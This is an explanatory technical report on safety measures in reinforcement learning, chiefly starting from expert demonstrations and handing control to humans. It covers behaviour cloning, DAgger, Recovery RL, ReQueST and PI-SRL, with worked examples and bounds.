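# Deferring to Humans and Starting from Expert Demonstrations as Safety Measures in Reinforcement Learning

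## Why trial-and-error learning needs outside help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to train robots, vehicle controllers and programs that operate computers. Some of the actions a system tries are bad, and in some settings a single bad action can break a machine, injure a person or permanently delete data. Two safety measures limit that harm by supplying knowledge the system could not safely gather for itself. Engineers can start the system from behaviour copied from an expert's demonstrations, so that its first actions are sensible, and they can have it hand control to a person when it is likely to fail.

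### A robot arm at the edge of a table

Suppose a robot arm has to push a drinking glass across a table to a mark near the edge. The *state* at each step here consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper and the glass. The arm takes an *action*, a small push in one of four directions, and receives a *reward*, say 1 when the glass reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts when a technician sets down the glass and ends when the glass reaches the mark, falls off the table or runs out of time.

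Training tries to find the policy with the highest *return*, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by how far off they are:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a glass that will reach the mark in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A *Q-value* gives the same thing for a state and a particular next action. If the arm had the correct Q-values for the best policy, it could take the action with the highest Q-value every time. It has none at first, so it must try actions whose results are still unknown, which is called *exploration*.

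A common exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the glass is one push from the edge. Each such step carries a 2.5% chance that a random action is taken and pushes the glass off, and over a hundred such steps the chance of at least one fall is about 92%. Experience doesn't lower this figure while ε stays fixed, because the random actions are chosen without regard to the Q-values. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

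How much a fall matters depends on whether anyone can put it right. An *incident* is any outcome the operators count as harm, and a *catastrophe* is an incident that nobody can undo or make up for later. If the arm were pushing a foam block, a technician would pick it up and training would resume after a few seconds. In contrast, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that if a self-driving car crashes, even superb driving afterwards can't make up for it.

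### Why the learner cannot work it out alone

Until the glass first falls, the arm has no experience that distinguishes the push that sends the glass over the edge from any other untried push. That push's Q-value is still the initial value the programmer set. A learner that explores randomly therefore has to visit a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments, a learner cannot completely avoid such states without knowledge from outside its own interaction with the environment.

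Methods that make the learner more cautious still mostly estimate risk through the same trial and error. The survey covers the large literature on these methods at length, including training for the best worst case instead of the best average. In one method, by Geibel and Wysotzki, the learner visits dangerous states less often once it has a good approximation of the risk, but it has to visit them to get that approximation. Similarly, if one subtracts a thousand points for a broken glass, the arm has to break a glass to find out where the penalty lies.

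Better algorithms alone would not remove this difficulty, which Plaut and colleagues illustrate with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot determine which is which from anything it can observe.

Suppose the good action gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad one gives 0, over $T$ steps, and two possible worlds differ only in which action is good. If the learner takes Action 1 with probability $p$, it loses on average $(1-p)T$ in the world where Action 1 is good and $pT$ in the world where it is bad. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more, whatever $p$ is. Theorists call this loss *regret*, and Plaut and colleagues measure it against a *mentor*, a person who shows the right action when asked. They want regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the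 average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average loss stays at $1/2$ or more in at least one of the two worlds. Adding a third action, "do nothing", doesn't help if it gives no reward, since the learner then misses the good outcome in both worlds.

Most of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some proofs periodically reset the learner to its starting state, and others require that every state be reachable from every other, so that any mistake is temporary. A less obvious approach is to compare the learner only with what it could still achieve after its own mistakes. Plaut and colleagues observe that a learner that has entered Hell counts as successful by this standard, because every action there is equally bad and so any choice is optimal. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game, but not for tasks where the learner could knock a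 glass off a table or injure a patient during surgery.

The usual practical answer is to train in simulation, which removes the danger during training. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that reinforcement learning usually needs a simulator because it explores at random so much, and that in many real domains nobody can build a perfectly accurate one. If the simulated table has a little more friction than the real one, a push that kept an object on the table in simulation may send it over the edge in the workshop. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general system will meet situations its laboratory never contained. This difference between the states a model was trained on and those it meets is called *distribution shift*. Simulation therefore reduces and postpones the problem, but some of it remains when the system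 is first used.

### Knowledge given before learning and knowledge given during it

A single hint from an expert is enough to solve Heaven or Hell. The learner can tell the two worlds apart if it has a recording of the expert taking Action 1, or if it can ask her what to do when it has to choose. Recordings made before learning and answers given during it have quite different weaknesses.

Demonstrations protect the early steps of training, when a learner starting from nothing performs worst. The simplest way to use them is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's recorded actions. But demonstrations do not show how to act in situations the expert never faced. A careful person who slides the glass along the middle of the table leaves no record of what to do when the glass is already at the edge. The copied policy will also be no better than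 the demonstrator, so engineers usually want to improve on it, which means exploring again. García and Fernández state that a good starting point alone does not prevent dangerous situations in later exploration, because the learner can reach states where it has no information on how to act.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) illustrates the trade-off between safety and exploration with a robot that has to cross irregular ground near a cliff. Demonstrated routes cover one region of the ground, and the robot looks for better routes by adding small random changes to the demonstrated actions. If it makes no changes, it never goes over the cliff but also never finds a better route. Larger changes let it discover new routes, some of which take it outside the region the demonstrations cover. The paper's algorithm, PI-SRL, then uses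 the demonstrated behaviour to return the robot to familiar ground, which assumes that the robot can detect that it has left.

Deferring to a human covers states that no demonstration reached, provided that someone is available to answer. But the system, or the person watching it, has to notice the danger early enough. Most of the asking methods in the 2015 survey judge risk from the current state only, which the survey warns may be too late. If a robot arm asks for help only once a glass is tipping, for example, the answer comes too late to save the glass. The answer also has to be good. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, but their result compares the learner only with its mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor can meet that standard and still be unsafe.

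Each measure covers part of what the other misses, which is a reason to use both. The theory mostly does not yet cover the combination. Plaut and colleagues, for example, assume a learner with no prior knowledge and leave adding an initial data set to future work.

### Where the two measures came from

The 2015 survey traces the idea of a program that takes advice to John McCarthy in 1959, before reinforcement learning took its present form. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) gave a human teacher a simple interface to a learning program. The teacher watched and supplied an action when she thought one was necessary. Otherwise, the program followed the policy it was learning.

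*On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse's 1996 doctoral dissertation, let the learner decide when to ask for help. According to the survey, the learner used one of two rules. It could ask on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training, or it could ask when the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state were close together, which was taken as a sign of uncertainty. The second rule works poorly in a maze, where one wrong step matters little because the learner can step back. The true Q-values are therefore close together in nearly every state, and the learner keeps asking however much it has learned. The rule can also fail when the Q-values are wrong but far apart, because the learner then doesn't ask at all.

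Other researchers were meanwhile studying how to learn from demonstrations, often using model helicopters. Algorithms of the time deliberately sought out poorly understood states to learn about them, and Abbeel and Ng observed in 2005 that on a real helicopter this may well end in a crash. They showed that, given a teacher's initial demonstration, a learner can come close to the teacher's performance with no deliberate exploration. Their method uses the demonstrations to model how the machine responds, rather than as behaviour to copy. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* summarises the method as a loop in which one records a human controlling the machine, fits a model to the data, computes the best policy for that model and tries it out. If the machine flies badly, the new data are added and the loop repeats. The proof depends on assumptions about how the machine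 behaves, and it covers the performance the loop eventually reaches, not the flights along the way, each of which tests a newly computed policy on the real helicopter.

García and Fernández surveyed this work in 2015. They separate methods that change what the learner optimises from methods that change how it explores, and put both demonstrations and teacher advice in the second group. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems for machine learning. It includes demonstrations and human oversight among the possible remedies, but warns that a learner might explore too often, or too fast, for people to check.

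### Who decides, and at what stage

The difference between the 1992 teacher and the 1996 learner is now a standard distinction. In *human-gated* handover, the person watches and decides when to intervene. An *intervention* is a single action or a period in which the person overrides the policy. In *policy-gated* handover, called "robot-gated" in robotics, the system decides when to issue a *handover request* to the person.

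Human gating needs no detector inside the system, and a person can recognise dangers that the system has no signal for, but the person must pay constant attention. The 2015 survey adds that teachers can be inconsistent. The same teacher may intervene in one situation but not in a nearly identical one, or change her mind about what is risky halfway through training. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues argue for policy gating from the operator's side. If nobody can watch all the time, the system has to recognise its own limits and ask for help. The person then no longer has to keep watch, but the system relies entirely on its detector to know when to ask.

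Some designs share control instead of switching it. Rosenstein and Barto, whose work the survey describes, blend the two actions:

$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

where $a_E$ is the learner's exploratory action, $a_T$ the teacher's, and $k$ runs from 0 (the teacher decides) to 1 (the learner decides). This suits tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as forces. It can also produce an action that neither party wanted. If there is an obstacle ahead and the teacher steers left while the learner steers right, the average goes straight on.

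When the arm defers to a person during training, the answer gets it past the present state and also teaches it what to do in similar ones, so requests should become rarer. In use, the policy is often fixed, so an answer helps only once and the arm will ask again in the same state. The danger also changes, because a trained agent may have learned a proxy goal, one that coincided with the true goal throughout training but differs from it afterwards. If the painted mark was always at the left end of the table, for example, the arm may have learned to push glasses left. Nothing in its training record would reveal this, and the error would first appear when the mark was on the right. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores whether asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations can deal with such cases.

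### Missed dangers and needless interruptions

Any rule for handing control to a person can fail by not requesting help in a dangerous state or by requesting it in a safe one. Either failure is trivial to eliminate alone. A robot arm that never requests help causes no needless interruptions, but it also gets no help in dangerous states. If it requests help before every push, it misses no dangers, but a person is then effectively operating it by remote control.

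In between, most requests can be needless because danger is rare. Suppose the arm makes 10,000 decisions in a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 9 of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe decisions produces about 109 requests, of which 100 are needless, and misses one dangerous decision. A more sensitive detector that catches all 10 but raises false alarms on 5% of safe decisions produces about 510 requests. The *interruption rate*, here measured in requests per decision, has risen from roughly 1 in 90 to 1 in 20 to prevent one more broken glass. Whether that is worth it depends on what the glass contains and what else the person has to do. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of requests separately in their mathematics, and require both to grow more slowly than the number of steps.

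## Building a starting policy from expert demonstrations

The starting policy matters a lot because it affects how often the arm enters dangerous states, which the detector could miss. To build this policy, engineers choose demonstrators, record what they do, fit a policy to the recordings by behaviour cloning, and test it before allowing any exploration. Each step affects safety, mostly by influencing which states end up in the recordings.

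### From demonstrator to tested policy

Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's habits along with her skill. If she often slides the glass within a centimetre of the edge and has never dropped one, the arm will take the same route with less precise control. The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards, so nothing in them marks the route as risky. A careful and consistent demonstrator is therefore safer to learn from than a fast one.

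The recording has to contain whatever the demonstrator reacted to. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact state uncertain. Suppose the demonstrator feels a glass start to slip and slows down, but the log holds only images. The log then pairs similar images with different actions, and the policy cannot learn when to slow down. Gao and colleagues say a usable record also needs observed outcomes. Engineers can use these later to train an estimate of risk.

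Given $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps each, behaviour cloning in its usual form searches the set $\Pi$ of policies that the network can represent. It picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}$$

Here $a_h^i$ is the action the demonstrator took in state $s_h^i$, at step $h$ of episode $i$. The term inside the sum is the *logarithmic loss*, which is large when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a low probability. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

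A policy that breaks glasses can still agree closely with the demonstrator on recordings held back from training, because those recordings contain only states that the demonstrator visited. Someone therefore has to run the policy and count the falls, ideally with a foam block first and a hand on the stop button. Even after 100 episodes without a fall, the true rate could be as high as about 3% per episode at the usual 95% confidence level.

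### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states its demonstrations cover. Over a 100-step episode, its chance of leaving them at some point is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The policy has no examples to follow outside those states, so further errors become more likely and tend to take it further away. This is *compounding error*, a distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions.

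Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take as their starting point. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the cloned policy $\hat{\pi}$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on states the expert visits. The expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfies

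$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the first error can happen at any step, with probability about $\varepsilon$, and every later step may then go wrong too. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound on the extra cost is 10, out of a possible 100. The bound is tight in that the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$ on some tasks.

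DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. In the first round the expert controls the arm, and engineers fit a policy to her actions. In each later round the policy controls the arm, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action she would have taken there. The engineers add these labels to the data, fit a new policy to the whole set and repeat. At the end they keep whichever policy does best in validation. Refitting on everything is optional: according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, gradient descent on each new batch can keep the same formal guarantees. (In some later variants, the system asks for labels only in states where it is uncertain.)

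The benefit is that the policy now has examples from the states it reaches itself. If its error rate on those states is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. At the same error rate and length, the extra cost is at most $0.1u$, against 10 for cloning. DAgger gets close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

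How good this bound is depends on $u$. If the arm pushes a foam block the wrong way, the expert can push it back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But if the arm pushes a glass off the table and every remaining step counts as a failure, $u$ can be close to 100, and the bound returns to about 10. The linear guarantee requires that an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes, which is impossible after a catastrophe.

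Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller learned to imitate a person's steering from shrunken images of the screen. With cloning, extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell after 15 rounds. It could still fall during the early rounds, but the game put it back on the track, which would not happen with a real vehicle.

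Their second test used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, since no demonstration had started from that position. Again, more expert data did not help.

### When errors need not compound

The square of the horizon is not inherent in cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain a guarantee in which the number of steps doesn't appear at all. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Until the first disagreement, the cloned policy and the expert pass through the same states, so the share of episodes that contain a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Such an episode can lose at most $R$, the largest possible total reward. The expected loss is at most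 $R$ times that share, and fitting with the logarithmic loss shrinks the share as the number of demonstrations grows. With $J$ now standing for expected total reward, the result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. For a million candidate policies, a total reward of at most 1, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.14, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

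This guarantee holds only if the network can represent the expert's policy, the total reward stays bounded, and the set of candidate policies doesn't become more complex as episodes get longer. If every step can instead earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows with the length of the episode, though only linearly. The condition on complexity is reasonable if one network with the same weights acts at every step, but fails if each step has a separate policy.

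With human demonstrators, I would expect the trouble to come from the representation condition.

 

If a person reacts to things the sensors don't record, no network can reproduce her policy exactly. Suppose the best available policy disagrees with her on 0.1% of steps. Foster and colleagues show that the dependence on the horizon then comes back for cloning that only counts disagreements. With 100 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step, the loss can again be around 10, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

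Their experiments avoid this problem by construction. On a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the loss stayed roughly flat as episodes got longer, but the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy, the loss grew with length. In the Mario test, by contrast, the expert had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner was a linear classifier working from image features, which probably partly explains why extra demonstrations did not help.

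Foster and colleagues also prove that under their conditions, no method that consults the expert during learning can beat cloning for every set of candidate policies. They still expect consultation to help in practice. In one example they construct, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can consult the expert needs to learn only the correction, while cloning has to learn the complicated pattern.

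How one counts the harm also matters for safety. If the only possible harm in an episode is one broken glass, $R$ is 1. Even the older analysis then gives $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ instead of 10, because the glass can break only once. This still allows an average of up to one broken glass every ten episodes.

### Adding the recoveries that experts leave out

A better demonstrator lets the glass drift towards the edge less often, so she records fewer recoveries. Engineers can collect more examples of recovery in several ways, which differ mainly in who controls the arm when something goes wrong.

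Corrective labels, as in DAgger, come from the states where the policy goes wrong. But an unreliable policy has to be in control to reach those states, and labeling a push as wrong does not stop the arm from making it. Engineers can reduce the risk by leaving the expert in control for some of the steps in early rounds. In the Mario test, where stages were about 4,250 long, halving the expert's share of steps each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the policy took over completely after the first round. Reducing the share by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

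Noise injection keeps the expert in control throughout. The software adds a small random disturbance to each push she makes but records the push she intended. The disturbances keep moving the glass off her path, so the recordings include many of her corrections. The noise has to be large enough to cause the kinds of errors the cloned policy will make, but small enough that she can still save the glass. Near the edge, there may be no noise level that meets both conditions, so it makes sense to use a foam block instead of the glass.

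Starting demonstrations off course on purpose is more direct. A technician places the glass two centimetres from the edge, and the demonstrator brings it back from there. This covers rare states with little effort, without waiting for anyone to drift into them, but somebody has to think of those states beforehand. Recovery is also impossible from some states. Gao and colleagues list safe termination and assistance alongside recovery as ways to deal with a failed attempt, and a demonstrator can show the arm how to stop as well as how to continue.

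### What bad examples can teach

Demonstrations, even those that include recoveries, show the learner what to do but leave it to infer what to avoid, so it can help to train on examples of failure too. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) sort a policy's own episodes into good ones, which earn a high reward within a cost limit, and bad ones, which exceed the limit or earn too little. They then train the policy to produce more good episodes and fewer bad ones.

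Their theory shows why both kinds are useful. Suppose the starting policy keeps to the cost limit on average, and the bad set contains episodes that are both costly and poorly rewarded. If a policy can avoid all of these episodes while reproducing the rest in proportion, it stays within the limit and earns at least as much reward as the starting policy. A policy trained on bad episodes alone also stays within the limit, but its reward may fall, as when a robot arm avoids breaking glasses by never moving. No one needs to know the cost function as long as someone can identify the episodes that broke the rules. However, the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so it permits occasional incidents, and in some environments no policy can avoid every bad episode.

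### Recovery RL: a risk estimate trained on violations

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collect violations on purpose before the robot starts to learn its task. For navigation, they placed the robot at various points and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task of lifting a red block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise close to it, so that blocks were likely to topple. From these recordings they train an estimate of risk:

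$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k} \, c_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. The estimate is the probability of a future violation, discounted by how far off it is. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, a fall that is certain to happen counts as 0.33 if it is five steps away and 0.26 if it is six steps away.

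During training, a *task policy* that pursues only the reward proposes each action. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained to lower the risk, acts instead. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take control five steps before the fall. The system then records the result as if the robot had taken the task policy's proposed action. Otherwise the task policy would never connect the dangerous push with a result and would keep proposing it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

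Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with other methods on six simulated tasks and one physical robot, a research version of the da Vinci surgical system, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They scored each method by adding one to both its successes and its violations, then dividing the first number by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the physical robot, where they ran each method three times.

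This ratio is an awkward measure of safety. A method with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations. The ratio also leaves out the staged violations, because it covers only the training that follows. The separate totals for the block-lifting task are better evidence. On that task, the version of Recovery RL that plans with a learned model had the most successes and the fewest violations. A version without such a model did much worse on the block tasks.

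Much of the benefit came from pretraining on data collected beforehand. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the pretraining, but much less when they stopped updating the risk estimate and recovery policy during training. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the risk had been detected but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the same estimate could be used to decide when to call a human supervisor.

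### ReQueST: judging imagined behaviour

Staging failures is reasonable with toy blocks but much less so with cars. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which moves the failures into a learned simulator. The system first uses random behaviour or safe demonstrations to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imagined episodes with that model, asks a person to score them, and trains a *reward model* to predict the scores. The agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the reward model, and it plans ahead using both models.

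The method selects informative imagined episodes. Some maximise the reward model's uncertainty and some maximise novelty. Others maximise the predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. A fourth kind minimises the predicted reward, so that the person labels unsafe states without anyone having to visit them.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Agents trained with older methods crashed in most test runs because they had found the goal early and never learned about the trap. With enough queries, the ReQueST agent's crash rate fell to 0%. However, the experiment used simulated people and a simple environment.

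In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with real people in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe. Contractors spent about 10 more hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

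ReQueST produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement-learning agent, and collected two of the three apples on average. The standard agent had no safety method beyond a penalty of 1 for falling, and larger penalties had stopped it from learning the task at all. Contractors caused most of the remaining falls while recording the exploration data. To test whether the simulator had learned about the edge only from these accidents, Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe recording, retrained the models and collected new judgements. They found no significant change in the agent's safety when deployed.

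### How many demonstrations, and how good

In the bound of Foster and colleagues, ten times as many recordings of a consistent expert cut the loss to a tenth. If the expert's choices vary in ways that affect the reward, the loss may fall only with the square root of the number of recordings, so cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many. Variation between equally good routes does not slow the improvement in this way. Pooling recordings from careful and careless operators probably slows it, because the policy's input includes the state but not the operator's identity.

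The kart experiment shows that repetition can add little when every lap looks the same. For the same reason, Rahtz and colleagues asked their contractors to explore instead of just collecting apples. They found that performance declined smoothly as they reduced the amount of data. They also think that giving contractors incentives to be more careful could bring the total number of unsafe events close to zero.

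These results mostly concern task performance. Recovery RL provides the most direct evidence on later incidents. In its block-lifting task, the researchers varied the amount of pretraining data and then compared successes with violations. They normally used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance fell significantly only below that. Those steps included deliberate failures. Data from flawless lifting alone would have contained no violations, and so nothing to train a risk estimate to predict values above zero.

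## Improving the demonstrated policy without unsafe exploration

Once a cloned policy works, engineers usually keep training it with reinforcement learning so it can outperform its demonstrator. They call this *offline-to-online fine-tuning* because the policy learns first from fixed recordings and then from its own attempts. The second stage can quickly undo the safety gained in the first. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this, but most of their experiments measure how fast the policy improves, and only a few count safety incidents.

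### How training undoes a safe start

Exploration noise is the most obvious danger. Suppose the demonstrated route passes 3 cm from the edge of the table, and each attempt shifts the glass sideways by a random amount at that point. If the shift has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the glass falls in about 1 attempt in 740, and at 2 cm it falls in about 1 in 15. Doubling the noise multiplies the falls by about 50, so the safe amount of noise depends heavily on how far from the edge the demonstrator kept the glass.

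Wrong value estimates can lead to unsafe pushes even without noise. The demonstrations show one push in each state, so the Q-values of the other three are guesses. Suppose the demonstrated push is worth 0.8 and the others 0.5, and each guess is independently equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. The chance that at least one guess exceeds 0.8 is 7 in 8, so an arm that takes the push with the highest Q-value will probably leave the demonstrated route because of an error. Trying the push corrects the estimate but may break the glass.

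The policy can also forget behavior it copied. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves pushes in the middle of the table can change pushes near the edge. If the new data contain few states near the edge, nothing corrects the change. The recordings also usually contain no rewards, so the first updates may follow Q-values that are still nearly random.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, tested whether starting from a safe policy is enough to keep later training safe. They pre-trained two standard algorithms to move around a simulated map while avoiding hazards, then gave them a target to reach. The pre-training did not make the later training safer and may have made it less safe, which they attribute to the difficulty of adapting to a new reward. Their starting policies came from reinforcement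 learning, not human demonstrations, but a policy cloned from demonstrations faces a similar change when it is first trained on a reward.

### PI-SRL: small changes around a safe baseline

PI-SRL, the algorithm from the cliff example, limits the noise and returns control to a *baseline* when the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. In García and Fernández's experiments, the baseline is an automatic controller that is safe but far from optimal. The learned policy is a set of stored cases, each pairing a state with an action. In a new state, the policy takes the action paired with the nearest stored state.

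Familiarity is simply the distance to that nearest stored state. If $d$ is the distance and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the stored states, the risk of a state $s$ is

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the average distance between successive states when the baseline is in control. A state with risk 0 is *known* and a state with risk 1 is *unknown*.

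Cloning starts with an empty memory. Whenever a state is unknown, the baseline acts and the algorithm stores the state and action. As the memory fills, the baseline acts less often. On a simulated car-parking task, the stored cases handled nearly every step after 40 to 50 trials, and the car never hit anything during learning. Storing every step the baseline took worked about as well on this task and in a simulation of running a company, but it often failed at balancing a pole and hovering a helicopter. In the helicopter task, a policy built from all 600,000 steps of 100 baseline episodes crashed continually, because small errors took it outside the recorded states. Storing only the unknown states avoided crashes and needed fewer than 50,000 cases.

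Before exploring, the algorithm estimates the value of each stored state by running the policy and averaging the returns. It then explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored action in known states. In unknown states, the baseline takes over until the system is back in a known state. When an episode ends, the algorithm discards it if its total reward is more than 5% below the best so far. Otherwise it replaces a stored action wherever the perturbed one did better than expected, and adds the unknown states with the baseline's actions. Discarding bad episodes keeps crashes from corrupting the memory, but the policy also learns nothing from them.

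García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks, three of which are in the table. Values of $\sigma$ can be compared only within a row, because the units of the actions differ between rows.

| Task | Largest reported $\sigma$ without failures | $\sigma$ with PI-SRL's highest reward | Effect of a tenfold larger $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 0.0009 | 0.09, with 78.8 collisions per 500 trials on average | Many more collisions, lower reward |
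| Helicopter hovering | 0.0009 | 0.009, with some crashes | More crashes, no gain in reward |
| Running a simulated company | 9 | 90, with a few bankruptcies | More bankruptcies, lower reward |

In each case the best-performing setting caused failures. On the parking task, the car collided in about 16% of trials at that setting, while the collision-free setting improved only slightly on the baseline. The helicopter results are more encouraging because a fair amount of the improvement was available without a crash. The cloned policy lost about 85,000 points per episode, and the totals over 5,000 episodes imply an average loss of about 36,000 at the crash-free setting and 15,000 at the riskier one.

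In the fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, increasing the noise beyond a certain level again caused more failures without improving the reward. The danger can also decline with training. At the high-risk setting, the failure rate roughly halved, from 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials to 117 in the last 8,000. The learned policy had moved towards the centre of the track, away from the states where the pole falls.

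Unlike methods that learn risk from experience, PI-SRL needs no failures to define an unknown state. In the same tests, the Geibel and Wysotzki method needed about 3,000 helicopter episodes to learn its risk estimate and crashed far more often in the meantime. In the company simulation, there were too few bankruptcies for it to learn the estimate at all.

However, the policy avoids failures at low $\sigma$ only if conditions stay the same. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering after cloning, the car hit the wall repeatedly, even with $\sigma$ at zero. A helicopter policy that crashed occasionally at the start still became near-optimal, but it crashed more along the way than one that started out safe. A policy that initially crashed in almost every episode never performed as well.

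Choosing $\sigma$ is also a problem. García and Fernández suggest starting very low and raising it until the policy is accurate or the damage is high. On a real robot, this would mean exceeding the safe limit in order to find it. The baseline must also act safely from states it may never normally reach. Gao and colleagues warn that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan. An automatic baseline can at least respond immediately and as often as necessary, unlike a person in the same role.

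### Keeping the demonstrations in force

Distance to a stored state measures familiarity reasonably well when the state is a dozen numbers, but much less well when it is a camera image. Methods for neural networks therefore mostly keep the demonstrations in the training process.

Keeping demonstrations in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the learner draws its training examples, helps keep the learner from forgetting them. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues published in 2018, never deletes the demonstrations. It also trains the learner to give the demonstrated action a higher Q-value than the others by a fixed margin. RLPD, which Ball and colleagues published in 2023, takes half of each training batch from earlier data and half from new attempts. Neither method stops the learner from taking a dangerous action, and the experiments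 measured scores and learning speed but did not measure incidents.

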